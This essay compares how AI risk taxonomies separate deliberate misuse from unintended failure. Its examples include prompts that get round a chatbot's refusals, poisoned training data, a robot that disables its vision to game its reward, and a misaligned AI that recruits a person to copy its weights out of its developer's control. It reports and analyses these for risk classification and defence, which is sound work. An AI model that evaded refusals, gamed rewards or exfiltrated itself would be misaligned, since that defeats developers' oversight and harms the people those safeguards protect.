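# Deliberate Misuse and Unintended Failure in the Classification of AI Risks

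## What separates misuse from failure

Most classifications of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish harm that a person causes on purpose from harm that a system causes by failing. The first is usually called "misuse", as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters, and the second "failure", as when a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice without anyone intending harm. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments commissioned, has separate headings for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Some of the disagreement over how to classify AI risks arises because writers use "misuse" and "failure" in different senses.

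### Basic terms

Harm covers injury, loss of money or property, violations of rights and damage to the environment. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A hazard is a state or capability that can lead to harm, whatever triggers the harm. A chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses is a hazard even when no one is asking about drugs, and so is its ability to imitate a bank's letters.

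An incident is an event in which harm occurs. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" only for potentially harmful events, a narrower sense than the one given above. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. Neither the OECD's definition nor the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mentions intent, so the scam letters and the medical advice can both qualify if the harm is grave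 enough.

A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service, such as a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer.

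### Two senses of "misuse"

In AI safety research, misuse usually means use by someone who intends to cause harm or commit a crime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, reserves the word for cases of people deliberately causing harm. "Deliberate misuse" is the unambiguous term for this, and "malicious use" is a common synonym.

Lawyers and engineers use "misuse" more broadly, for any use outside the maker's intended purpose. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The user's motive is irrelevant. A nurse who calculates a dose with a writing assistant misuses it in this sense even though she means well, which is called "unintended misuse".

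Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, collected computer mishaps for decades. His *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015), an index made up mostly of one-line summaries, marks intentional human misuse with a capital H and accidental misuse or other inadvertence with a small h. The index gives an H to an eBay fraud that took $1,000 from each of a thousand buyers of nonexistent laptops, and an h to an hour in which United Airlines' website accidentally sold round trips from San Francisco to Paris for about $30.

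Later writers have mostly drawn the distinction less clearly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) separates its subject from "unintentional forms of AI misuse", such as algorithmic bias. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019), by contrast, argues that "misuse" implies deliberate agency, so a scheme organised around it overlooks the many failures that come from oversight. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses the word most broadly, applying it even when a language model gives incorrect medical advice because of limits in its training data and a user relies on it. On that usage, the scam letters and the medical advice are both misuse, so the word no longer distinguishes deliberate harm from unintended failure.

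### Three questions in one word

Much of the confusion between misuse and failure clears up when three questions are asked separately: Did a person mean harm? Did the system depart from what its maker intended? Who could have prevented the harm? People often treat the word "misuse" as answering all three. But calling a fraudster's chatbot-written scam letters misuse doesn't establish that the chatbot worked properly or that only the fraudster could have prevented the harm.

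Intent needs careful handling, since a fraudster wants money and may be indifferent to the victim's suffering. Brundage and colleagues therefore judge harmful outcomes from the victim's point of view. They define malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and accept that readers will differ on what is malicious. Asking only whether someone meant harm also misses differences that Scott and Yampolskiy capture with four levels: accidental, negligent, intentional without malice, and malicious. Someone who deliberately causes a failure but hopes for a benign effect belongs in the third level, but a yes-or-no question would group that person with people who had a pure accident.

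A system's behaviour may count as intended or unintended depending on whether it is judged by its formal specification or by what its maker wanted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot whose designer rewards it for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none. This would satisfy the reward formula, but Amodei and colleagues treat it as an accident because they judge the robot by the objective its designer had in mind, even if the designer specified it only informally. Computer engineers had earlier taken a similar view. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) measure failure against the function a system is meant to perform. A service can therefore comply with its written specification and still fail, if the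 specification described the function badly. People may recognise the failure only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

AI safety researchers also use the term misalignment, for a system that pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. Accidents also depart from the developer's intent, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates the two because a misaligned system knowingly acts against that intent, whereas in an accident neither people nor AI systems realise what their decisions will lead to.

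Scott and Yampolskiy grade each case by how hard it would have been to prevent, from trivially preventable to unpreventable, and treat this grade as independent of human intention. Two of their ratings support this. They class IBM Watson's unsafe cancer treatment recommendations as accidental and the use of fake pizza pictures to collect points in a Domino's app as malicious, yet they rate both as preventable only with great difficulty. The scale does not cover who was responsible for prevention, and they admit that their ratings of agency and preventability are partly subjective. Preventability is also not fully independent of intention, because they define a negligent failure as one that somebody could have foreseen but did not. Their scale of intention therefore already includes a judgement about foresight, which is close to a judgement about prevention.

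Usually more than one party could have helped prevent the harm. The chatbot's provider could have trained it to refuse to write scam letters, an email service could have filtered them, and a bank could have held the payment. In the medical case, the provider could have tested the chatbot's advice, and a hospital that deployed the chatbot could have had a doctor check that advice. The fraudster meant harm and nobody in the medical case did, but this difference does not determine which of these parties should have acted.

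### Four kinds of case

Crossing the question of intent with the question of departure gives a grid of four cells.

| | The system worked as its maker intended | The system departed from what its maker intended |
|---|---|---|
| **A person meant harm or a crime** | A fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters | Customers show an app fake pictures of pizza and collect loyalty points |
| **No one meant harm** | Scheduling software fits shifts to hourly business needs and leaves workers with erratic hours | Watson recommends unsafe cancer treatments |

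The scam letters belong in their cell only if the provider built the chatbot to write such letters on request. Many providers add safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful behaviour or use. If the provider had trained the chatbot to refuse such requests and the fraudster found a wording that got round the refusal, the chatbot departed from what its maker intended, and the case moves one cell to the right. Amodei and colleagues give an example without this complication, in which a criminal trains a "smart hacker" system and uses it to break into a website. The criminal is the maker, so the system does what its maker wanted. Amodei and colleagues call this abuse and contrast it with security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition system.

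The scheduling software is the hardest of the four to place. Scott and Yampolskiy describe software at Starbucks that optimised for the company's hour-by-hour needs and gave workers unpredictable shifts. If the designers cared only about staffing, the software did what they intended. If they also wanted tolerable working hours but left that out of the objective, the case looks much like what Amodei and colleagues call a negative side effect, and it belongs with the accidents. The outcome for the workers is the same either way. Scott and Yampolskiy list it as a failure and code it as negligent and trivially preventable. They also apply the word "failure" to Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They grant that this software has exactly its intended effect, but count it as a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful. "Failure"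 therefore also has two senses, a system's departure from its maker's intention and a result that an observer thinks bad, and "system failure" is best kept for the first.

The pizza app shows that misuse and failure can occur together. The customers cheated, and the app accepted pictures it should have rejected. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Avižienis and colleagues count two faults when an intruder runs an exploit, a script that takes advantage of a weakness in software. Running the exploit is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system while it is in use. The weakness, such as a buffer that the program does not check, is typically a nonmalicious fault that a developer left inside the system by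 mistake. An attack from outside usually needs an internal weakness like this to succeed.

On this account, malice belongs to one of the causes and failure is the effect, so such an event can be both misuse and failure. A system failure that a person deliberately triggers or uses to cause harm can be called an "exploited failure". Lin and colleagues want a firm line between unintended harm (safety) and intentional attack (security), but they also concede that misuse often lies where the two meet. Misuse can still occur without failure, as with the criminal's hacking system, which works perfectly, and failure can occur without misuse, as when Watson recommended an unsafe treatment with no attacker involved.

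### Where the division came from

The distinction between misuse and failure is older than modern machine learning. Neumann (1995), in *Computer-Related Risks*, gave reliability and safety problems one chapter and security vulnerabilities another. His table of ten sources of computer risk, which Scott and Yampolskiy reprint, lists wilful misuse alongside inadvertent mistakes in use, program bugs, equipment malfunction and acts of God. Neumann also saw connections between the categories. One chapter (its opening is reproduced by O'Reilly as *Chapter 4. Causes and Effects*) compares accidental and intentional causes, and defines a weak link as a point at which either a failure or an attack can stop a system from meeting its requirements. His later index lists an overloaded web chat with the Dutch royal family twice, once as a flaw with a question mark over intentional misuse, and once as a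 security problem with no mark for a flaw.

According to Avižienis and colleagues, engineers working on dependable computing found that considering only nonmalicious faults addressed just part of the problem, and a 1992 book added intentional malicious faults to the field's taxonomy. "Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) classifies faults by eight criteria, which in theory allow 256 combinations, and identifies 31 of these as likely. One criterion is whether the person had a malicious objective. Another, applied only to nonmalicious faults, is whether the act was deliberate. An operator who knowingly breaks a procedure without realising the damage it may do commits a deliberate, nonmalicious fault, and so does a developer who accepts weaker protection to save money.

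The literature on AI treated misuse and failure in separate works. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the process went wrong: the designer may have written the wrong objective, chosen a good objective that was impractical to check often, or had the right objective but a system that learned badly. They mentioned security and abuse near the end of the paper, among related problems for other researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 paper's problems to real cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

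"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Brundage et al., 2018) covers the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which it distinguishes from AI safety, or work on unintended harms. Two of its 26 authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which set aside abuse and security problems. The 2018 paper includes both, since its scope covers anyone who deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another's security. It excludes threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competitors who cut corners on safety to get ahead. Later writers would call this structural risk.

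## The case for a separate category of malicious intent

The main reason for giving malicious intent its own category is that an attacker deliberately searches for failures that other users would meet only by chance. Suppose a provider has trained its chatbot to refuse to write scam letters, but a few odd wordings get round the refusal. Ordinary customers find such a wording only by luck, and most have no use for a scam letter. A fraudster tries one wording after another until something works, keeps the letter that brings in the most money, and repeats the request for each new victim, looking for another wording if the provider blocks the first.

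Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob repeats the computation when the message arrives. If the two numbers differ, he knows the text has changed. The checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and attaches a fresh checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, a similar number that nobody can compute without a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

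Attackers can also choose which failure to cause. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a system that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers added malicious records to the training data at a rate of 8%, and the dose changed by about 75% for half the patients. Clerical errors at the same rate could also do damage, but they would probably push doses in different directions and partly cancel out.

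*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that designers can hardly predict every way real inputs will differ from training data, and that motivated adversaries will probably keep finding new ones. Repairing a flaw permanently prevents one accident, but an attacker may respond by looking for another flaw.

### Search and chance in numbers

Suppose that each request to a chatbot independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a certain failure. If p is that chance, the probability of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 0.1% for a user who makes 100 requests and about 95% for an attacker who makes 300,000 varied attempts.

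The number of failures doesn't distinguish deliberate misuse from accidents, though. A million users who make 100 requests each will produce about 1,000 failures by accident. If every failure did the same harm and the attacker stopped after the first, the accidents would be a much bigger problem.

Reducing the failure rate does less to stop the attacker than to prevent accidents. If the provider halves the rate, accidents fall by half, to about 500. The attacker would still succeed about 78% of the time with the original 300,000 attempts, and would need 600,000 to get back to a 95% chance. Doubling the attempts may take little extra effort if a script sends the requests. To hold the attacker's chance to 5% over 300,000 attempts, the provider would have to cut the failure rate nearly sixtyfold, to about 1 in 6 million.

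Once an attacker finds a wording that always works, the failure rate in ordinary use hardly matters. The attacker can send that wording 10,000 times and cause ten times as many failures as the million ordinary users combined.

Limiting the number of attempts does far more against this attacker than halving the rate. If the provider closed an account after 1,000 suspicious requests, and the attacker could not open another, the chance of finding the failure would drop to about 1%. The same limit would not prevent any of the 1,000 accidents, because no ordinary user makes more than 100 requests.

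All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real requests are not. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's chance of producing a given behaviour by sampling many answers to it. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest chances, and that a model will occasionally give a harmful answer to some requests it nearly always refuses.

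Failures concentrated in this way can help an attacker a great deal. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 belongs to a type that fails 1% of the time, and that all other requests are safe. The average failure rate is still 1 in 100,000, and a million users still produce about 1,000 accidents. But an attacker who knows which type to send needs only about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of causing a failure, instead of the 300,000 needed if failures were spread evenly. An attacker who sends only safe types causes no failures, even after 300,000 attempts.

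Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. The formula overstates the attacker's chances if thousands of variations on one idea all fail for the same reason, and understates them if the attacker learns from near misses. Accidents also come in clusters, since many users may ask about the same new drug in the same week.

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict rare failures before a model's release, when evaluators may have only hundreds or thousands of test requests and the public will send billions. They found that the highest chance of failure in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set, so evaluators can extrapolate from a small test. In their misuse experiments, a model wrote requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 requests, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure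 in 86% of cases.

They used the same method to forecast power-seeking actions by models, so this part of the calculation does not depend on a user's intent. However, the adversaries in their misuse experiments did not change their approach in response to refusals. The results therefore do not show how accurate such forecasts would be against a persistent attacker, and such attackers are the main reason for treating malice separately.

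A single failure rate can also mislead because the rate depends on how hard someone tries to make the model fail. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) discusses a test of GPT-4-0314, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and checked whether it would disclose them. It never did so in response to a plain request, so a provider that tested only plain requests would have put the risk at zero. After one example in which the model disclosed personal data, the rate rose to 51%, and after three examples it reached 84%.

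### Deterrence and expertise

People who mean harm can be deterred, which is another reason to treat malicious intent separately. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that police can intercept an attack and that the prospect of prison makes most people unwilling to attempt one. They consider such institutions fairly effective against deliberate, severe harm. When a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose that nobody intended, there is no attacker to deter, although the threat of liability may lead its provider to test it more thoroughly.

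Shah and colleagues also worry that AI could weaken this protection. It may give more people access to weapons expertise, and automation may let one person do what used to require accomplices. Laws and defences take time to adapt. AI may help attackers escape detection, but it may also help the people looking for them, and Shah and colleagues are unsure which side will gain more. If deterrence weakens, providers will have to rely more on safeguards that don't depend on it.

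Planning for attackers also requires different skills from checking quality. A threat modeller asks who might attack, what they want and which route they would take. A quality tester checks whether the system does what it should under expected conditions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who audit AI systems at the company Eticas, give this difference as their reason for separating "Security and Misuse" from "Reliability". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the term "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks do not have.

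Microsoft's experience provides some evidence that engineers can use the distinction. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, two of whom worked there, the company changed its software development process based on their taxonomy. Its engineers received a threat model to work through before deploying machine-learning systems, and its security staff received a standard process for classifying weaknesses. This account comes partly from the company itself and describes how people worked, so it is not evidence that the change reduced harm.

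Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a useful rule for dividing risks. They split a risk if assessing it takes two different methods, and they merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. By this rule, risks should be divided by intent wherever attacks need a separate test. Yet their own example of leaked personal data puts the plain request and the adversarial ones in a single subcategory under privacy, with one combined grade, so different testing conditions evidently don't always require separate categories.

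### Where each scheme draws the line

Classification schemes with a separate category for malicious intent define that category differently. Some include attacks on an AI system, and others include the use of an AI system to harm someone else. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters without having to trick it fits only the second definition.

Siva Kumar and colleagues were concerned with attacks on systems. They define an intentional failure as one in which an active adversary subverts a machine-learning system to make it misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". They list 11 intentional failures and 6 unintentional ones, and neither list includes a person using a compliant chatbot to commit fraud. Other taxonomies had covered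 one kind of failure or the other. Siva Kumar and colleagues put both in one document so that developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers could share a vocabulary.

Lin and colleagues' definitions also leave out the case of someone who asks a chatbot for scam letters. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The harm from scam letters is intended, and asking for them is not an attack on the chatbot. However, Lin and colleagues list the use of chatbots to produce disinformation or malicious code under security, so their examples go further than their definitions. They favour a firm line between safety and security because they think it would help researchers choose suitable methods, funders allocate money, and policymakers write rules that fit each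 kind of risk.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues' Security and Misuse category includes the intentional use of AI capabilities for harm, attacks specific to AI (such as poisoning training data), and ordinary cybersecurity weaknesses. A weakness exists whether or not anyone attacks it, so even this category is not purely about intent. Their Reliability category covers incorrect or inconsistent outputs and systems that fail to maintain acceptable performance under expected conditions.

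Shah and colleagues distinguish four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally instructs an AI system to take actions that cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** an AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, but did not know that they would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
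- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

This definition requires misuse to go against the developer's intent, so it excludes a criminal who trains a hacking system and uses it as planned. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, omits that condition and defines misuse as a human deliberately using an AI system for harmful purposes. It also uses "accidents" where the full paper uses "mistakes".

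Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what a system "knows", which they interpret very broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies within the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A loan-screening system that has learned to reject minority applicants is therefore misaligned. A chatbot that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, with no information about where the user is, has made a mistake. Neither case involves a person who means harm, but Shah and colleagues put them in different areas because they expect different remedies to work. Examining the loan system could reveal its bias, but the chatbot has no information about the funeral for an examination to find.

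The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into three categories. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The categories are meant to help readers analyse different mechanisms of harm, and the report states that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Its discussion of manipulation shows why this qualification is needed, because it falls under malicious use but also covers AI companions that developers designed to keep users engaged, which can foster psychological dependence without anyone intending it.

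Shah and colleagues make the same qualification, saying that their four areas are "not a categorization". They imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) out of the developer's control. This would be both misuse and misalignment, and they would start by applying the remedies for each.

### Different remedies in one plan

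Intentional and unintentional harms call for different remedies, but that does not mean each set of remedies needs its own category. Shah and colleagues define their areas by the remedies that suit them. Chin instead treats intent as one of seven dimensions of a risk, alongside others such as whether a model causes harm by succeeding or by failing. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, also records intent as a separate property. Chin still lists separate measures for intentional and unintentional risks.

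Many of the measures have some effect in both situations. The effects in this table are inferred from how each measure works, not measured.

| Measure | Who proposes it, and for what | Effect when someone means harm | Effect when no one means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Chin, for intentional risks | Make it harder to hide or to return after a ban | Almost none for an honest user who gets a wrong answer |
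| Limits on who can use dangerous capabilities | Shah and colleagues, for misuse | Keep the capability away from likely attackers | Expose fewer people, but leave the error rate unchanged |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Shah and colleagues, for misuse | Stops a thief from removing the safeguards | Almost none |
| Monitoring | Shah and colleagues, for misuse and misalignment | Detects attempts, so the provider can block the user | Can catch harmful outputs, if the monitor looks for those as well as for suspicious users |
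| Checks on each action before the system carries it out | Shah and colleagues, for mistakes | Block harmful actions, unless the attacker can fool the check | Block actions outside safe limits |
| Release in stages | Shah and colleagues, for mistakes | Limits early damage, but an attacker can wait | Reveals failures while the stakes are low |
| Analysis of what caused past failures | Chin, for unintentional risks | Shows which weakness to repair, though the attacker may find another | Guides redesign |

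Identity checks, access limits and protection of the weights would do little if nobody meant harm, while monitoring and checks on actions are useful whether or not anyone does. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access control against misalignment as well as misuse, because in their second line of defence they treat the AI system as an untrusted insider.

Access limits can also fail against an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed 11 attacks and judged that 7 of them do not violate the traditional technical notion of access or authorisation. The attacker sends queries, as any authorised user might. In one of their examples, someone adds noise to an X-ray image and the system's prediction changes from normal to abnormal. They also list noisy images among unintentional failures. A model that coped better with noise would reduce both problems, although an attacker can choose the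 most damaging noise. The remedy for this attack therefore includes redesign and testing, which people usually associate with accidents.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* takes a similar view of repairs. It proposes that practitioners share their models' failures in a common database, like the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Designers could respond to a new kind of failure by collecting more training data or adding rules to handle the troublesome inputs. Either response could help whether an attacker or an ordinary user found the failure.

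Shah and colleagues suggest that protection may also carry over in the other direction, so that defences against adversaries should be strong enough to prevent harm from mistakes too. This is true of Alice's authentication code, which detects noise as well as Eve's changes, but not of identity checks, since a doctor whom the provider has verified can still receive a wrong dose. A provider that plans for attackers therefore still has to plan for accidents.

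Shah and colleagues wrote about harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which they think a mistake alone is unlikely to cause. They also rely on ordinary safety engineering. Their argument is weaker for everyday failures, which defences against attackers can make worse. Lin and colleagues note that aggressive training against attacks may reduce a model's accuracy on harmless inputs.

The difference in remedies therefore justifies separate entries in a plan, but it does not require mutually exclusive categories. Even Lin and colleagues call for one framework to manage both safety and security, with testers who look for both accidental failures and openings to attack. A separate heading for malice is still useful in practice because planners might otherwise overlook attackers. The 0% result for plain requests to GPT-4 shows how much they could then miss.

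A hospital that offers patients a chatbot could list wrong drug doses as one risk with two entries, one for accidental errors and one for people who deliberately try to cause them. The entries would need different estimates. For accidents, the hospital could multiply the failure rate by the expected number of requests. For attacks, it would have to estimate how many people might try, how many attempts they could make before someone stopped them, and how much harm they could do with a prompt that worked.

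## The case that intent hides negligence and competition

Critics object that classifying AI risks by intent hides both the negligence of people who release AI systems and the competition that pushes them to take risks. A provider that saw wrong doses in its own tests and released the chatbot anyway fits neither of the hospital's two entries. Nobody at the provider wanted to hurt patients, so a scheme based on intent would put the injuries under failure, together with errors that no reasonable test would have found.

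### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the labels "misuse" and "accident" both direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either a person who misused the technology or a system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then concentrates on that step, trying to change a malicious user's motives or access, or to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases policymakers look for one person who could have greatly reduced the chance of harm by behaving differently.

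Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They call this a structural perspective and want it to complement the misuse and accident perspectives.

AI can change people's incentives. If it helped one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused an AI system and no system had failed. Incentives can also change how people use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. Policymakers like Work know that such weapons can cause accidents, so warning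 them to be careful would add little.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crash that at first looks like a plain technical failure. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

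Nine months after that article, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report supports part of this account but complicates the rest.

The commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

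The car also had two emergency braking systems, and Uber had restricted them for different reasons. One came from Volvo, which built the car, and was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

The other system was Uber's own. When avoiding a collision would take harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. If the danger remained, the car then braked to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact,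 and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its brake avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but the result supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that the brake could have prevented the crash if it had not been disabled.

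Their account of the motive has weaker support. The NTSB gives technical reasons for restricting the brakes, and the evidence of commercial pressure comes mainly from journalists. Insiders told Business Insider that the car's creators had prevented it from braking hard in an emergency. A summary of the same investigation on Slashdot, *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, describes pressure on engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration. The technical and commercial explanations are compatible, since braking for false alarms makes the ride rough.

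Uber's later changes suggest that the technical obstacles were not severe. By December 2018 it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. It had also dropped the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45. Uber could presumably have made at least the radar change before the crash if it had been willing to take the time.

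About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which it told the NTSB allowed it to put more test cars on the road. But Fortune (2019) reports that other companies developing self-driving cars, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. So competition may have encouraged Uber's choice but did not force it.

The crash is also an awkward case for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test, which is whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

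Replacing that operator would have done less to prevent another crash. People are very bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The structural argument better explains why such crashes were likely than why this one happened.

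The NTSB did name the operator's distraction as the probable cause, which is the kind of last step Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. It then listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's own impaired crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It addressed its recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle agencies, and Uber. Federal rules required no safety standard for automated driving, and Arizona let companies test without applying for permission. The NTSB's evidence for a structural cause therefore concerns missing regulation more than rivalry. Its report also shows that people can call an event an accident and still examine causes well before the last step.

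### Whether a known side effect is an accident

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that people should stop dividing existential risks from AI (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) into accidents and misuse. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulation stops them. Calling the result an accident, he argues, makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

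In the discussion below his post, he objected that "a known side-effect is not an accident." A factory owner who dumps waste into a river to save money does not want to kill the fish, but it would be odd to call their deaths an accident if the owner knew they would die.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper that divides risks into four areas, replied that "accident" can imply plenty of blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

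The Tempe crash shows how much the use of "accident" varies. The NTSB published its findings as an "accident report", but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement that the crash was not an accident because it was predictable and avoidable. Both of the men who disagreed about the word in 2023 could have cited this document in support. Classification should depend on whether the people responsible foresaw the harm, which the word does not reliably convey.

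Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction on different grounds. Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do, kills everyone. Byrnes thinks it is worth having words for whether the people who switched it on wanted that. He says newcomers tend to assume that warnings about such an outcome must be about villains, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

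Krueger answered that intentions are less clear-cut than this suggests and perhaps best seen as incomplete specifications. Byrnes accepted that "accident versus misuse" is a bad pair of categories for AGI. If two countries at war each used AGI and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and each system might have done what its designers wanted. But he considered such cases exceptions.

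Byrnes's question is worth keeping because the answer shows whether there is an attacker to deter. But it cannot be the only question, because the answer is "no" both for a developer who could not have foreseen the harm and for one who expected it. Seb Farquhar, another participant, came close to this view when he placed negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse.

### Degrees of intent

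Criminal law has long had names for what lies between deliberate harm and accident. Many American criminal codes distinguish purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post about Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea, gives a similar list, which includes "oblique intent" for a known side effect and "accident" for harm nobody could have been expected to foresee.

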